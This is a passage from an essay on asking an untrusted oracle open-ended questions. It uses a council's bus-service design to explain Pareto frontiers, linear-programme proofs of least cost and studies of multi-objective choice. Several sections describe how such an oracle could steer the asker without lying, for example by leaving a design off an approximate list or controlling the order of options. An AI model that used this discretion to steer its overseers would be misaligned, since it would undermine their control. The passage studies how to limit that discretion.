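Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine, are a more impressive case. The translated program must behave as the rules of the programming language require the original to behave, and that condition applies even to programs nobody has written yet. Many sequences of instructions can meet it, some faster than others, so speed can still be a hidden quality. But a translation that changes what a program does is wrong whatever the customer's tastes.

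Communication protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, benefit from arbitrary choices. When one computer sends another a large number, it can begin with the first digits or the last. The order hardly matters as long as both computers use the same one, so everyone is better off if the specification's author just picks one.

These successes support Rittel and Webber's distinction more than they refute it, because people largely agree on what it means to sort a list or deliver a message. The successes also took much practice. Engineers tried several versions of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, before publishing its standard specification in 1981. They could write it precisely because they had seen earlier versions at work. They corrected it for decades, and each correction benefited everyone who used the protocol. A consolidated edition replaced the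 specification in 2022.

Buildings can have tested specifications too. Simon considered house design an ill-structured problem only when the architect is trying to be creative, not when he uses a standard design. A council could likewise borrow the specification of a neighbouring town's library, whose users have learned over ten years what the specification left out. But Rittel and Webber also warned planners against copying San Francisco's subway in a city that looks similar, because a difference in where people live or how they commute may matter more than all the similarities. The council could at least visit the neighbouring town's library before deciding.

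## Which parts of an open-ended question do have a unique answer?

A council that doesn't yet know which design it wants can still ask what the cheapest one would cost. That question has one right answer no matter how many designs there are, and so do several other questions about the whole set of designs. These questions leave an untrusted oracle little or no discretion, and the answers can help the council choose for itself.

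Say the council wants a bus service from the surrounding villages to its new clinic, and exactly five designs meet its requirements.

| Design | Cost (£ thousand a year) | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 |
| B | 102 | 22 |
| C | 110 | 20 |
| D | 115 | 21 |
| E | 130 | 12 |

One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every stated measure and better on at least one. C dominates D, because it is both cheaper and faster. Nothing dominates A, B, C or E, so those four form the *undominated set*, or Pareto frontier. "Which service should we run?" has five acceptable answers, but each of these questions has only one:

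| Question | Answer | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the requirements be met at all? | Yes | Any valid design |
| What is the least possible cost? | 100 | A design at that cost, and a proof that none costs less |
| How long can the journey be if the cost stays within 10% of the least? | 20 to 30 minutes | A design at each end, and a proof that none lies beyond |
| Is C or D faster? | C | A calculation for each |
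| Which designs are undominated? | A, B, C and E | The four designs, and a proof that no other design improves on the list |

The comparison of C and D is the easiest to check, as long as the council supplies the data and says exactly what it is measuring. C could have a shorter average journey than D but leave one village with a much longer ride.

Most of the other answers combine a claim that something exists with a claim that nothing better does. An example proves the first claim, but the second covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

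### Proving that nothing is cheaper

Suppose every valid service must run at least 20 trips a day and offer at least 480 seats. A large bus has 48 seats and a minibus has 16. Running one daily trip for a year costs at least £8,000 with a large bus and £4,000 with a minibus. If x is the number of daily trips by large bus and y the number by minibus, the cost in thousands of pounds is at least 8x + 4y. Dividing the seat requirement by 16 gives

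3x + y ≥ 30 (seats)  
x + y ≥ 20 (trips).

This is a *linear programme*, a problem in which the cost and the requirements are all sums of fixed multiples of the unknowns. Design A has five large-bus trips and 15 minibus trips, which meet both requirements exactly and cost 40 + 60 = 100. The least cost is therefore no more than 100. To prove that it is no less, double both requirements and add them:

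8x + 4y ≥ 60 + 40 = 100.

The left-hand side is the lowest possible cost of running x and y trips, so no valid service can cost less than £100,000. In a large model, the oracle may need enormous computing power to find design A and the right multipliers (2 and 2 here), but the checker only has to multiply and add. The council's other requirements can't invalidate the proof, because they only rule designs out.

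Other multipliers may give a weaker bound. Doubling the seat requirement and ignoring the trips gives 6x + 2y ≥ 60, which shows only that the cost is at least £60,000. But whenever a linear programme has a least cost, some set of multipliers gives a bound equal to it. The same sum can also prove that requirements are impossible to meet. If the council capped the budget at £95,000, the cost would have to be at least £100,000 and at most £95,000. An oracle that reported failure could supply the two multipliers as its certificate.

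The cheapest mix may not be unique when trips must be whole numbers. If the council wants 496 seats instead of 480, the first requirement becomes 3x + y ≥ 31, and the same multipliers prove that the cost is at least 102. However, a mix that costs 102 would include half a trip. Since 8x + 4y is a multiple of 4 when x and y are whole numbers, the true minimum is at least 104. Six large-bus trips with 14 minibus trips cost 104, as do five with 16. If the council asks for the cheapest service, the oracle can choose between these two mixes, which gives it one bit of discretion. It has no discretion if the council asks only for the least cost.

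Here one extra step closed the gap between 102 and 104. Larger whole-number problems can need a very long proof that rules out many cases.

### Getting from a number to a service

Even if the council knows that the least cost is £104,000, it still doesn't know which buses to run. If the oracle reveals a design to prove that the figure is achievable, the council reads a design that the oracle picked. The checker could instead examine the design privately and pass on only the number, as Christiano's filter did with proofs, but somebody the council trusts would then have to design a service.

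The number would help her. If her first attempt costs £108,000, she knows that further work can save at most £4,000, and she may decide that a better route through the villages is worth that much. The council could also use the figure to judge a contractor's bid. But if the hard part is finding any affordable service, the council still lacks what it wanted from the oracle.

The council can narrow the options by asking more questions. Is there a service for £104,000 with only five large-bus trips? Is there one that also stops at the school? Each question has one right answer, and the council decides which condition to keep. This is like Christiano's digit-by-digit search, but guided by the council's wishes instead of alphabetical order. Once only one design is left, the oracle can output it in full.

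As with the genies, every "no" needs a proof, or the oracle could steer the council away from the school. The council controls only the features it thinks to ask about. If it runs out of questions while 50 designs remain, a tie-break or the oracle will determine which one it gets.

### What a range leaves out

If the council accepts any design costing up to 10% more than the cheapest, much as energy planners do, it can choose A, B or C, which have average journeys of 20 to 30 minutes. Whichever design it prefers, it would have to spend more than that to bring the average journey below 20 minutes.

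Not every value inside the range is available. For example, none of the five services takes 25 minutes. The council also cannot combine the best ends of two ranges, because no service costs 100 and takes 20 minutes. Describing the possible combinations is much harder than finding separate ranges. Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues (2024) note in *Funplex* that methods for computing the complete boundary of the acceptable energy plans become infeasible with more than ten variables of interest, even on powerful computers.

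The answer also depends on the allowance, as it did for the energy planners. With an allowance of 9%, C no longer qualifies and the fastest journey becomes 22 minutes, so the council should know how close C was to the limit.

### Proving that a list is complete

The undominated set shows how the measures trade off across all the designs. To prove that A, B, C and E are the whole set, the oracle must show that these services exist and that five other kinds do not:

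- one costing less than 100
- one costing less than 102 and taking less than 30 minutes
- one costing less than 110 and taking less than 22 minutes
- one costing less than 130 and taking less than 20 minutes
- one taking less than 12 minutes

Any service that escapes all five descriptions, as D does, is no better on either measure than one of the four on the list.

*Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presented the first machine-checkable proofs for lists of this kind. The solver works on problems written as yes-or-no variables and logical conditions. Each time it finds a solution, it adds a condition that rules out any solution that isn't better on at least one measure, then searches again. The list is complete when the solver can prove that no solutions remain. Recording the proof increased the running time by an average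 of 14% to 29%, depending on the search method.

The list of undominated score combinations is unique, but the list of designs may not be. The proof guarantees one design for each combination, and several designs can share the same combination. Suppose two routes both cost £102,000 and take 22 minutes, one past the school and one past the supermarket. The pair (102, 22) belongs on the list of scores either way, but an oracle that supplies the designs could return either route.

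A plan is also undominated only on the measures that somebody has stated. D may be the only service that stops at the school, but the council would never learn that from this list. For energy planning, Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, propose finding the undominated plans first and then looking for varied plans that are nearly as good. D costs under 5% more than C and takes 5% longer, so a 5% allowance would put it back on the list.

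### When the list is too long

A complete list can be enormous. Suppose the council could also build any combination of ten bus lanes, with costs doubling from £1,000 to £512,000, and every £1,000 spent saves passengers one second. Each of the 1,024 combinations has a different total cost, and the more expensive of any two is always faster. None dominates another, so all 1,024 belong on the list. With 20 such lanes, the list would have more than a million options.

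Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, prove that a much shorter approximate list always exists. For a chosen margin, such as 10%, the list contains, for every possible design, one that is at most 10% worse on any measure. To build the list, they divide each measure into bands whose upper end is 10% above the lower. The bands form a grid, and the list includes one undominated design from each cell that contains any.

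If the worst score on each measure is ten times the best, 25 bands cover the range. Two measures then give 625 cells, most of which will be empty. Five measures give nearly 9.8 million, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few measures. The proof shows only that a short list exists, and finding one can still be hard.

A short list gives the oracle back some discretion. With a 10% margin, B and E are enough to represent all five bus services. B costs 2% more than A but is much faster, and it takes exactly 10% longer than C. C and E are also enough, since C costs exactly 10% more than A and about 8% more than B. Both lists meet the definition and neither can be shortened, so an oracle that wants to keep B from the council can offer C and E.

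The council could fix the grid itself and ask for the cheapest undominated design in each cell, which would leave only one possible list of scores. Where the council drew the lines would then determine whether B and C fall in the same cell, and so whether C appears.

Approximate yes-or-no questions can also have more than one correct answer. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that finding a short list efficiently depends on being able to take a set of targets and either produce a design that meets them or state that no design beats them all by a chosen margin. If the targets are £105,000 and 23 minutes, the answerer can produce design B or truthfully reply that nothing beats both by 10%, so a checker would have to accept either answer.

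### Choosing before seeing the designs

People can state their preferences before the search, choose from the results afterwards, or alternate between the two. Stating them first makes a unique answer easiest to define. If the council values each minute off the average journey at £1,000 a year, it can add £1,000 to each service's cost for every minute of its average journey and choose the service with the lowest total. That is B, at £124,000, compared with £130,000 each for A and C.

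The value placed on a minute determines the choice, which is A below £250, B between £250 and £2,800, and E above £2,800. C is never chosen, because it beats B only if a minute is worth more than £4,000 and beats E only if a minute is worth less than £2,500. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, notes that weighted sums generally miss undominated designs of this kind. A council that asks for the cheapest service with a journey of no more than 20 minutes does get C. Either way, whoever writes the specification makes the choice without having seen the services.

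Aims written in advance can miss part of what makes a cancer treatment plan acceptable. In one treatment for cervical cancer, doctors place a radioactive source inside the body, and an international protocol sets numerical aims for the dose to the tumour and to nearby organs. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri‐objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy* that a program following these aims produced plans that surpassed every aim but were still clinically unacceptable.

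The problem was where the radiation went, which the protocol's numbers did not fully describe. Specialists from two hospitals added further aims over several rounds of feedback, and the program now offers a set of plans, each balancing the original and new aims differently. When a clinical team reviewed the results for six patients, three of the four versions tested had at least one acceptable plan for every patient, but the fourth did not, even with the extra aims.

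### Choosing afterwards

If a checker has confirmed that the list is complete, the asker can make the decision by choosing from it, but the choice may still be a poor one. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, let doctors explore the undominated radiotherapy plans for 22 patients they had already treated. The doctors moved sliders, on average nine for a prostate case and 15 for a brain tumour, and watched the dose change. Specialist planners had made the original plans with similar software.

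Two weeks later, the doctors compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. They preferred their own in five cases and the planner's in 12, and had no preference in the other five. The difference was not statistically significant, and a second doctor who reviewed the ten prostate cases preferred the doctors' plans in five and the planner's in three. Still, the study gives no evidence that doctors end up with plans they like better when they control the trade-offs themselves. The doctors did say that seeing how one dose rose as another fell helped them understand the cases better.

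Practice may make it easier to choose among many trade-offs. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, a paper on a cancer of the upper throat, describes this choice as especially demanding for doctors with little experience of it. A council that buys one bus service every ten years would also have little experience of such choices.

### Alternating between the two

In an *interactive method*, people see a few designs, react to them, and get new ones based on their reactions. They learn what is possible without reading the whole list. In Ceyhan's test problems with three measures, the undominated set had about 4,900 members on average, and the simulated users looked at 6 to 25 designs.

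Ceyhan's own system, ParetoChat, uses a language model to turn ordinary requests into settings for a conventional optimiser. In tests, an AI playing the user looked at only five to seven designs on average, fewer than with two older methods, but the quality of its final choices was less consistent. The tests don't show how well people would do with the system.

The language model has discretion in how it translates a request. In a trial on assigning food orders to couriers, the model turned a request for a solution "between" two earlier ones into weights of 0.47 for travel to the restaurant, 0.44 for late delivery and 0.09 for late pickup. The user had specified none of these numbers. If the council asked for a "balanced" bus service, the model could value a minute at £2,000 and return B, or at £3,000 and return E. Ceyhan found errors in translation and recommends showing users the weights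 so they can correct them.

The council can avoid the translator by asking questions that each have a unique answer:

| Longest average journey allowed | Least cost (£ thousand) | Extra cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | |
| 22 minutes | 102 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 110 | 8 |
| 12 minutes | 130 | 20 |

The first eight minutes saved cost £2,000, the next two cost £8,000 and the last eight cost £20,000. The council chooses each limit after seeing the previous answer, and the oracle supplies only a number that the checker can confirm. With these four questions, the council finds every undominated service, including C, which would not be the best choice at any value placed on a minute. With ten measures instead of two, the council would have to set nine limits at a time and could easily miss the combinations it would like best.

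### What the experiments compare

There is little direct evidence on which approach suits people best. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) reviewed 48 experiments with interactive methods. Only three compared these methods with choosing afterwards, and all three used a computer as the decision-maker. People took part in 30 of the 48, but 18 of those had a single participant, who was often one of the researchers.

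*Experimental consideration of preference in decision making under certainty* (Corner and Buchanan, 1995) compared stating preferences with searching freely, using university students and a problem with three criteria. Both methods agreed with the students' own overall rankings better than the other techniques tested, so stating preferences explicitly did not obviously mislead them. The students liked the free search more. Some students ranked the options in a way that a formula could capture, but others did not, so no choice of weights would accurately specify the second group's preferences.

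In free search, a person's final choice can depend on the order in which the options appear, and this weakness matters more when the answerer is untrusted. In Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius's *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, management students settled on an answer unexpectedly fast, and their choices were persistently *intransitive*, meaning that someone might prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. If an oracle controls the order, it may be able to steer a person with such preferences without hiding a design or misreporting a score. The council can remove this influence by setting the order itself or by looking at all the options together.

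*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (2024) describes two hospitals that tried a mixture of the approaches for prostate cancer. Each hospital explored the trade-offs on ten past patients and used its preferences to set up an automatic planner. The planner then produced a single plan for each of 20 other patients, with marked improvements over the plans used in their treatment. The hospitals chose the trade-offs in advance, but after seeing real plans. This works when new cases resemble the earlier ones, as prostate cases often do, but a town planning its first clinic bus has no earlier cases to learn from.
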